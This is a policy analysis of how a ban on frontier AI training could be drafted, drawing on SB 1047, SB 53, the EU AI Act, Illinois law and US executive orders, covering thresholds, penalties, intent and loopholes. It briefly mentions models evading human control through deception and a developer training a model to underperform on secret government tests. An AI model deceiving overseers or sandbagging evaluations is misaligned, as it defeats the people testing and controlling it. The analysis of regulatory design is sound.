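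SB 1047's penalty percentages would have to be much higher in a ban. At $2 per chip-hour, 10 per cent of the cost of 10^26 operations is $14 million, which a large company would treat as a licence fee. If the company expects the model to earn a profit of $1 billion and thinks it has an even chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter it, or about 14 times the cost of the compute. The fine could be smaller if the company also had to surrender the weights, provided it had not already made its profit. New York has cut its penalties instead. The original maximums of $10 million and $30 million match SB 1047's percentages for a $100 million run, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the 2026 amendments lowered them to $1 million and $3 million.

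A fine based on compute costs also shrinks as chips improve, so a company that broke the ban later would pay less for training the same model. The legislature could avoid this by setting the fine per operation. At $10 million for every 10^24 operations above a limit of 10^26, a company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be fined $200 million, regardless of which chips it used or what they cost.

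## How can a model be presumed covered, argued out or designated?

SB 53 has no procedure for exceptions. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and one trained with less is not, regardless of what the model can do. Under the EU AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the upper tier, but its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The drafters of a ban might want a similar procedure, because any fixed threshold will sometimes stop a harmless run or miss a dangerous one.

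### What the EU presumes

Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve.

The comparison with the best model is hard to apply directly, because the Act does not specify which tests to use or how close a model must come to count as a match. Article 51(2) avoids this difficulty by setting a presumption at 10^25 operations.

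In principle, a model can also qualify without passing the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models in the world would belong in the upper tier as soon as it had those capabilities, without a Commission decision. But the company that trained it would have to determine this itself. Until the Commission adopts other tests, its guidelines base the duty to notify on compute alone.

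A ban could not sensibly copy this comparison. A developer that planned a small run but found a better training method could commit an offence because its model turned out unexpectedly good. It would also protect the leading companies, because their existing models would set the standard when the ban began and a weaker competitor that caught up would break the law.

### Arguing a model out

A provider that notifies the Commission can argue under Article 52(2) that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider can try to show either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

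Suppose a company plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that answers questions in several smaller European languages. It first trains much smaller versions, measures how their test scores improve with compute, and extrapolates to predict the full-size model's scores. The European Commission accepts such forecasts as well as results from a finished model. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the number of parameters, the training data and methods, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle.

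The provider must produce this evidence. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard but may require less than disproving the presumption.

The company in the example would have a fairly good case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by only 20 per cent. By Epoch's estimates, some models released in 2025 used more than eight times as much compute. Many other providers could make the same argument. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, about 50 released models will lie between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. If most of their providers succeeded, exemptions would be the norm, and the Commission would do better to raise the threshold.

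It is much harder to argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk, and the guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed. Providers cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards, because the Commission sees these as ways of managing a risk that is still there. The safeguards count instead towards the provider's duty to reduce risk.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it notifies the provider.

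The Commission can also reverse an acceptance. If the company in the example later added 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning and connected the model to software tools, it would probably have to notify the Commission again, because the facts behind the decision would have changed substantially. The Commission could then change its decision. It could also do so if it learned that the company's original information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

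### Designating a smaller model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to follow it.

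Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. Most of the criteria about a model's design can be assessed before training, but those about its performance and use cannot.

| Annex XIII criterion | Would a developer know it before training? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes |
| Quality or size of the dataset | Size yes, quality partly |
| Training compute, measured in operations or indicated by estimated cost, time or energy use | Yes, as an estimate |
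| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Yes |
| Benchmark results and other evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Only as a forecast |
| Impact on the EU market through the model's reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No |
| Number of registered end users | No |

The EU AI Act uses training cost much more safely than SB 1047 does. Cost is only one sign of how much compute a developer used, so a fall in chip prices cannot by itself take a model out of the upper tier. Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption that a model has a wide reach, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

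The Annex does not weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. The Commission can therefore designate a model that nobody anticipated, such as one trained with 6 × 10^24 operations on unusually good data, or designate a model mainly because thousands of businesses depend on it. Considering business use makes sense in a law about products on a market, but it has little bearing on which training a pause should forbid, because a model has no users before it is trained.

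A designation based on Annex XIII takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Backdating the duties is fair because the provider could have known from its own compute total that the rules applied, whereas the provider of a smaller model designated under Annex XIII could not.

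### No known use so far

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a provider rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission designating a model under the AI Act. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the guidelines describe the acceptance of a rebuttal as a decision sent to the provider and do not mention announcing it. The Commission has also been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

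In late August, though, the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and it was reviewing the replies in October, Arab 48 reports. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the rules. By mid-October, incidents at AI labs had become the rules' first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

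The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that the law covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it can search the web. The designation gave OpenAI four months to comply with the additional rules. It applies to a service and depends on the size of its audience, not on the training compute or capabilities of the models behind it.

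### A capability definition with numbers attached

EO 14110 combined a definition based on capabilities with a compute threshold. Section 3(k) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, usable in many contexts and containing "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

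Like the Commission's rule, the Biden administration's definition disregarded safeguards. It covered a model even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. Both rules are sensible, because someone who steals a model's weights can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

A company could not know whether a model it was planning would meet this definition. The order therefore applied its reporting duty to "potential" dual-use models and used interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, to determine who had to report.

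Section 3(k) and the compute threshold for reporting did not cover quite the same models. A model with 7 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens. If those tokens were DNA sequences, the developer had to report the model, even though it was too small for section 3(k) and its data was narrow. The difference was probably deliberate, since a specialised biological model may be dangerous at a size where a chatbot is not.

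Section 3(k) would work badly as the text of an offence. "High levels of performance" and "serious risk" don't specify how to measure a danger or how much of it is too much, the two uncertainties that led the Supreme Court to strike down the deportation law in *Dimaya*. Whether someone could "easily" modify a model depends on what other people know how to do. Even the size condition is imprecise, because a court would have to decide whether 12 billion parameters are "tens of billions". The condition can also pick out the wrong model, since Falcon 180B meets it and Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon, does not.

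A ban could still use a definition like this outside the offence itself. The legislature could define the offence by a number of operations, so that criminal liability would not depend on the meaning of "serious", and list the dangerous capabilities as the reasons for the prohibition. A regulator deciding whether to permit or stop a run would then have criteria to apply, and a court could check the decision against them.

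### EO 14409 and the classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a "covered frontier model" category that has no compute threshold. He signed it after new AI models had shown that they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far faster than people. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) singles out a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

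Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for the new category. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that threshold but must consult other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

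The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was intended only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental new versions. His account may describe what the White House intended, but a developer could not rely on it because the order contains no such condition.

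The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but still withheld (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

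CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered. As of December 2026, the government does not seem to have publicly named any covered model.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them. But Hickok objects that smaller companies and researchers cannot find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Without a security clearance, even people who build the models may not know.

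A developer that guesses wrong about a secret threshold loses little in a voluntary programme, but under a criminal ban the secrecy would deny it fair notice of what is illegal. The government could publish the score that makes a model illegal and keep only the questions secret, but a developer still could not predict its model's score before training it. The category is also too narrow for a general pause, since a model that excels at biology but is poor at hacking would presumably fall outside it.

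According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary programme can miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also cannot become a ban, because section 3(c) bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or permits, including for developing models. Conner nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Participation may not be voluntary in practice if companies feel they cannot refuse the government.

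Section 3(b)(i) of EO 14409 would be worth copying in a ban. It lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court thought vague business regulation was easier to accept where companies could ask officials before acting. A ban could give developers a right to an answer, make the answer binding on prosecutors, and set a deadline for it, which the order does not.

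### Permission before the run

Under a ban, tests of the finished model come too late for a rebuttal, because the developer has to commit the offence to run them. The EU's procedure avoids part of this problem by accepting forecasts, so in principle a provider can argue its case before training starts. A ban could treat that argument as an application for permission.

A mistake is harder to correct under a ban, however. If the Commission believes a forecast of modest capabilities and the model turns out to be among the world's best, it can reverse its decision and the provider takes on the duties of the upper tier. If a regulator makes the same mistake under a ban, the forbidden model will already have been trained by the time the mistake is discovered.

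Giving permission in stages is probably the best answer to this objection. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a developer applies to use 1.6 × 10^26. The regulator could first allow training up to 1.2 × 10^26. The developer would save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and stop while the regulator's testers compared its abilities with the forecast. If the results were within the predicted range, the developer could continue to 1.4 × 10^26 and stop again. If the forecast was wrong, the model would be only somewhat beyond what the regulator had already judged acceptable.

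Pausing a training run for review is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $4.8 million a day, so a two-week review would cost $67 million if the chips stood idle. The developer could recover some of that by using the chips to serve existing models. The tests may also miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so the testers would need to fine-tune the checkpoint themselves. But deciding in stages gives the regulator evidence about the actual model, which it wouldn't have if it made a single decision before the run.

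Under the EU's rule, a developer's arguments do not suspend its duties. The equivalent under a ban would be that training above the limit stays illegal until the regulator agrees. A ban would also need a deadline for the regulator's reply and should treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise an overworked office could authorise a frontier model by missing the deadline. A developer with written permission should be safe from prosecution for everything it did within the terms, even if the regulator later withdrew the permission. A court could reasonably require the developer to produce the document.

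Even with stages, a cautious regulator would probably refuse most applications for general language models. It would be more likely to let a company use slightly more compute to retrain an existing model whose abilities are known.

### An order to stop a named run

Designation could also help a ban cover dangerous models below the compute limit. If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, a regulator could designate it and forbid its developer to train it further, release it or copy the weights. The regulator could not punish the developer for the original training, which was legal at the time. If the developer had already published the weights, designation would not recover the copies others had downloaded.

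A regulator could do more by acting during training. A ban could allow it to order a developer to stop a named run of any size that was likely to produce a dangerous model, and make it an offence to continue after receiving the order. This would avoid most of the legal difficulties with capability definitions, because the order would identify the run and the developer would not have to guess whether its model was dangerous. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the developer received the order and kept training, and power and chip records could show that training continued. The order would also have to cover any further training of the same weights under another name or by another company.

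The United States has already acted against individual models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can evidently act quickly when a particular model worries them. But these measures restricted who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training one.

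Proposals for new powers have also tended to focus on deployment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Under a pause, the government would need to be able to intervene before deployment, because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, without deploying it.

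The main practical difficulty is that the regulator would have little time to act. On a cluster at EO 14110's reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about nine days. A regulator that learned of the run only when it started would have little chance to test a checkpoint, reach a decision and deliver an order. Developers would therefore have to report their plans well in advance, including for runs far below the limit. Even then, the regulator would need some reason for suspicion, such as alarming results from a similar model or a warning from an employee, so a run that looked ordinary would finish before anyone tried to stop it.

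Officials could also abuse such a power. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho, this followed a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic sued. A court permanently blocked one of the main designations because it violated the Constitution and proper procedure, but an appeals court let a second one stand. These measures concerned government purchasing, but officials who could halt any company's training at will would have much more leverage in such a dispute.

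The law would therefore have to limit this power. An order should give technical reasons tied to listed capabilities, and it should expire after perhaps 30 days unless a court renews it. The EU gives providers a draft decision and a chance to reply before it rejects their arguments, but a training run could finish during that exchange. A developer under a ban should therefore have to stop first and get a hearing within days. EU providers must wait six months for the Commission to reconsider a designation, which would be far too long for a company with an idle cluster.

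If a regulator keeps issuing stop orders against training runs that pose the same danger, the law should also set a published compute threshold for such runs, as EO 14110 did for biological data at 10^23 operations. Developers would then know the threshold before buying chip time.

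## When does coverage begin, and which developers and models fall outside?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on the first day of a run planned for 1.2 × 10^26, no frontier model exists yet. The other three instruments also apply their thresholds to a model, not to the act of training it. All four still create some duties before the model is finished, and drafters of a ban could build on those clauses.

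The wording that comes closest to tying coverage to an act is in a regulation the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out EO 14110's reporting duties (Federal Register, 2024). The Department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later, and the rule never took effect.

| Text | Words closest to describing an act | When the first duty arises |
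|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 | "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" | When the company shows its intent |
| Commerce's proposed rule | "Conducting any AI model training run" | At a quarterly notice, up to six months before the run |
| EU AI Act | The threshold "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" | Within two weeks of either event |
| SB 1047 | "Before beginning to initially train" | Before training starts |
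| SB 53 | "initiated the training" and "intends to use" enough compute | When training starts |

### Planned, started or finished

EO 14110 had to cover future models to have much effect. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* repeats a report in Time that an administration official had said current models would not reach the threshold but the next generation probably would. The order's wording did not quite fit this purpose. It called for reports on planned training, but its interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" above 10^26 operations, and a planned model has not yet been trained. A company that kept its plans private could also have argued that it had not "demonstrated" any intent.

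The Commerce Department's rule would have applied to anyone who conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, so nobody could halve a total by counting them as one. The rule would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, universities, American citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States, whether or not they meant to sell the model.

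Because the rule counted operations per run, a developer that trained the same weights in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations could have argued that neither run exceeded the threshold. A ban could keep the verb "conduct" but apply the limit to the model's total operations across all runs.

Companies would have had to notify the Department on the 15th of January, April, July and October of any run planned for the next six months. The Department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company could still have planned and completed a whole run between two notices. If it decided on 16 April to start training on 1 May, a cluster of about 100,000 H100s could have finished 10^26 operations by the end of May, before the next notice was due on 15 July. A ban would need to require notice a fixed period before training starts, such as 60 days, and should forbid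 starting without it.

The EU's two-week notification period is also long compared with a fast run. The same cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about three days and 4.8 × 10^25 in two weeks. A provider that began training the day after finishing its estimate could therefore pass the threshold well before the last day for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1), although the Article also requires it to notify "without delay". It can keep training after it notifies, and the notice need contain little more than the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the provider calculated it.

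In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the duty to notify fairly broadly. It expects notice once a provider can foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, even if training has barely begun. A provider's other duties during development are less clear. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to explain them but that the Commission's guidelines contain no significant explanation.

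SB 1047 had the strictest timing. A developer that began training a covered model without the required security, shutdown capability and safety protocol would have broken the law on the first day, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. But the bill did not define when initial training begins, and developers usually run many small experiments before the main run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the "large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experiments. A ban could require developers to file plans before that run starts, but it should count operations from the first one that adjusts weights the final model inherits. Otherwise a developer could keep the first 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, out of the count by calling them an experiment.

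A developer becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. From then on, the law's whistleblower protections apply and a large developer must also have a published risk framework, but the transparency report is not due until deployment. Some duties depend on a finished "frontier model". If thieves stole the weights halfway through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and used them to injure someone, the developer might not have to report the theft under a literal reading of SB 53, because the stolen model had used only 6 × 10^25 operations.

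Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. This wording doesn't mention the computing power a person intends to use, so a developer could argue that nobody is covered on the first day of a run, when little computing power has been used. A court would probably disagree in a civil case, but the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favor, would strengthen the argument under a criminal ban.

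The Illinois law also has a clause worded as a prohibition. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statement covers matters such as the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and failing to file it costs $1,000 a day. Over a 29-day training run, that would add up to $29,000, while the computation would cost about $140 million. A ban could use the same structure but require a regulator's permission instead of a disclosure statement. It should say "train" rather than "develop", because "develop" might include buying data or hiring researchers.

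### Proving what a developer intended

If a ban covers starting a run with the intention of passing the limit, prosecutors will need evidence of a plan, and large runs produce plenty of it. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, training general-purpose AI models takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes about 84 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or 100,000 chips for five weeks. At $2 per H100-hour it costs about $169 million, so somebody senior must approve the budget and somebody must reserve the chips.

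The run's settings may be better evidence of how much compute the developer intends to use. Developers usually set a schedule at the start for making smaller adjustments to the weights as training goes on. If the schedule ends after 20 trillion tokens, the model's size and the six-operations formula give the intended total. But some newer schedules have no fixed end, and a developer could choose one to leave its intentions unclear.

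Budgets and reservations can have innocent explanations. A company may reserve 100,000 chips for several small runs or to serve existing models to its customers. The evidence becomes convincing when a chip reservation, a budget and a training schedule all imply the same total.

Developers also make conditional plans, such as stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations unless early results are promising. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would have hurt the driver only if the driver resisted still had the intent to harm that federal law required. A court might treat a conditional plan to pass the limit the same way, but a ban should settle the point in its text. It should also specify that a plan to continue only with official permission is lawful.

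The Commerce rule would have defined "knowledge" as American export controls do, although its operative clauses never used the word. Under those controls, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. This standard would help against a company that avoided estimating its total compute.

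A ban could depend less on intent if it required developers to file a maximum number of operations before any large run and made exceeding that maximum an offence. A prosecutor would then compare the filed maximum with the number of operations the developer used. If a developer filed 9.5 × 10^25 operations but reserved enough chips for 2 × 10^26, an inspector would have good reason to watch the run closely, though the reservation alone would not prove a crime.

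### Models that nobody sells

The AI Act's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. This means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act regulates only models placed on that market. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market.

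Two exemptions apply to the whole EU AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

These exemptions suit a law about products. In a ban on training, Article 2(8) would exempt nearly everything, because training is development that happens before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) would be almost as damaging, since an AI company could keep a model for its own researchers and describe the whole run as scientific research. The exemptions also make the EU's early notice easier to avoid, because a company that plans to keep a model in-house can argue that it isn't a provider and need not notify, then decide to release the model after training.

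According to the European Commission, a company places a model on the market even if it only uses the model in internal processes, provided those processes are essential to a product or service offered to others or affect people's rights in the EU. A company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model would probably be covered. If it used the model only to design its next model, it could argue that no customer depended on that use.

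A ban on training has to apply before a model is released, and the American texts come closer to this than the EU AI Act does. EO 14110 applied to development whether or not the company released anything. SB 1047 would have required a risk assessment before a developer used a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, including writing the company's own software. SB 53 is weaker. It requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but it requires a transparency report only when a model is deployed, which it defines as making the model available to a third party.

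Of these clauses, an exemption for internal models would probably create the largest gap in a ban. A developer could finish the forbidden training, use the model to speed up its own research and keep it ready for when the ban ended. Thieves could also steal the model. A ban should apply to training regardless of what the developer plans to do with the model.

### Narrow models

SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute its training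 used. The Commission's examples include models that transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather.

SB 1047 had no such filter, so it would have covered a weather model that passed both the compute threshold and the cost test. The Commerce rule would have applied to "any AI model". EO 14110 was less clear, because its interim threshold referred to any model while the reports it required concerned dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters considered every model above the threshold to be dual-use.

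Exempting models that are not general-purpose spares useful scientific models that few people fear, but under a ban the exemption would be easy to exploit. A company could train a model on software and mathematics with 2 × 10^26 operations and maintain that it was not designed for generality. Such a narrow model could still be excellent at hacking or AI research. The company could also broaden it later by fine-tuning it on ordinary text with 10^24 operations. It would then break the ban only in the last 0.5% of the training, too late for anyone to prevent the rest.

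Another problem with the EU's version is that it depends on what the finished model can do. A ban would work better if it covered every model above the limit and let a regulator authorise narrow ones.

### Small companies and governments

SB 53's $500 million revenue test for the fuller duties includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Illinois uses the same figure, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), however, says that in New York a frontier model must also have cost more than $100 million in compute, probably because it describes New York's act as it stood before the amendments of March 2026.

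WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that opponents of the Illinois bill argued the revenue test would exclude fewer companies as the industry grew. A ban's drafters should worry about the companies the test excludes. At $2 per chip-hour, a startup with $3 billion from investors and no revenue could pay for about twenty training runs of 10^26 operations. Counting affiliates' revenue doesn't solve this, because SB 53 counts only companies under common control, and a large technology company can finance a startup without controlling it. A ban's coverage therefore should not depend on revenue.

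Governments are another exception. SB 1047 applied to a "person", which it defined to include only nongovernmental bodies. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 applies where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, although SB 1047 would still have covered other uses of the same model. State legislators have little choice about this, because federal law overrides state law. But if a national ban exempted government contracts, a company could train the largest model in the world for a defence ministry, and other countries would then be unlikely to keep to a pause.

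A company could also avoid a state ban by training elsewhere. Latham & Watkins notes that the Illinois law, for example, applies to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The Commerce rule would be a better model for a national ban because it covers citizens abroad and foreign branches, though proving what happened in a foreign data centre would usually require that country's help.

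### A lower threshold for biology

Only EO 14110 had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The Commerce Department left these models out of its 2024 rule and planned a separate survey for them.

Without a lower threshold for biological models, a ban at 10^26 operations would allow them to be trained with up to a thousand times the compute at which EO 14110's coverage began. This matters little if the ban is meant only to stop the development of ever more capable general models, but a great deal if it is also meant to prevent engineered pandemics.

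A lower limit of 10^23 operations would extend the ban to university laboratories. Training at that scale takes about 70,000 H100-hours and costs $140,000 at $2 an hour, which many of them can afford. The limit would also have forbidden ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained with about 10^24 operations in 2024. A ban on biological models would therefore need a stronger case than the reporting duty did, and probably a permit system for medical research.

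The word "primarily" would also let some models escape the lower threshold. A general model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 1 per cent of them on DNA, would have used 9 × 10^23 on biological data. That is nine times the lower threshold, but the model would not be primarily biological. A developer could also avoid the threshold by adding enough ordinary text to its sequence data. A safer rule would count the operations spent on biological sequences, whatever their share of the total.

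### Which clusters count

EO 14110 defined a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A is connected to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if no cable runs from A to C. SB 1047 used the same numbers but did not require a single data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

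An inspector can check theoretical speed fairly easily by counting the chips and looking up their peak performance, but each chip has several peak figures. Morrison Foerster estimated that the threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, half the number implied by the Commission's figure for the chip. It used 1,979 trillion operations per second, Nvidia's figure for calculations with sparsity, where the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Training rarely uses this feature. The Commerce rule excluded it by specifying speed "without sparsity" but, like the order, did not specify the precision. With 8-bit numbers, the threshold is about 50,000 H100s even without sparsity, so a cluster of 60,000 would be above or below it depending on the number format.

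It was also unclear whether the order's network threshold of 100 gigabits per second applied to each connection or to all of a machine's connections together. The Commerce Department proposed raising the figure to 300, which would have excluded slower networks. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, which was sensible because Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

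Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build clusters just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips just below the limits of American export controls. Under a reporting law, the government would miss some information about these clusters, but under a ban, a developer could use one to hide an entire forbidden run. A cluster of 90,000 H100s is below the threshold at 16-bit precision but could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days, and a cluster of 10,000 could do so in less than ten months. To ensure that no unregistered cluster could reach 10^26 operations within a year, a ban would have to require developers to register clusters of about 8,000 H100s or more, or roughly 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

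EO 14110's clause on foreign customers of American cloud companies had a similar weakness. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a run had to be reported only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster at the threshold speed. A customer could have avoided the report by using a smaller cluster for longer. A ban should use cluster size to decide who must keep records and admit inspectors, but not to define which runs are forbidden.

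### What a cluster operator could check

SB 1047's customer checks applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again. It also had to keep the customer's IP addresses and the times the customer logged in to manage the machines. An operator that failed to do this faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

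Almost any cluster is "sufficient" to train a covered model if the customer keeps it long enough, so that standard is hard to apply. A ban could instead base the duty on chip-hours. For example, it could require an operator to run the checks once a customer had bought 10 million H100-hours within a year, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

An operator can verify how many chips a customer rents, how long they run, and roughly how much power they use and how much data they exchange. It usually cannot see the model or its training data, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep both secret. Power use and network traffic may suggest that a customer is training a model instead of serving one to users, but the operator cannot tell from them whether the model had already been trained elsewhere with 8 × 10^25 operations. A developer could also buy 4 × 10^25 operations from each of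 three operators and pass 10^26 without any of them seeing more than a third of the run. Only a regulator that received reports from all three could calculate the total.

EO 14110 was better designed in this respect because its cloud reports would have gone to the government. It also proposed that foreign resellers of American cloud services report their customers' runs, which would have made it harder to hide a run behind an intermediary. But those reports covered only foreign customers, and a ban would need them for domestic customers too.

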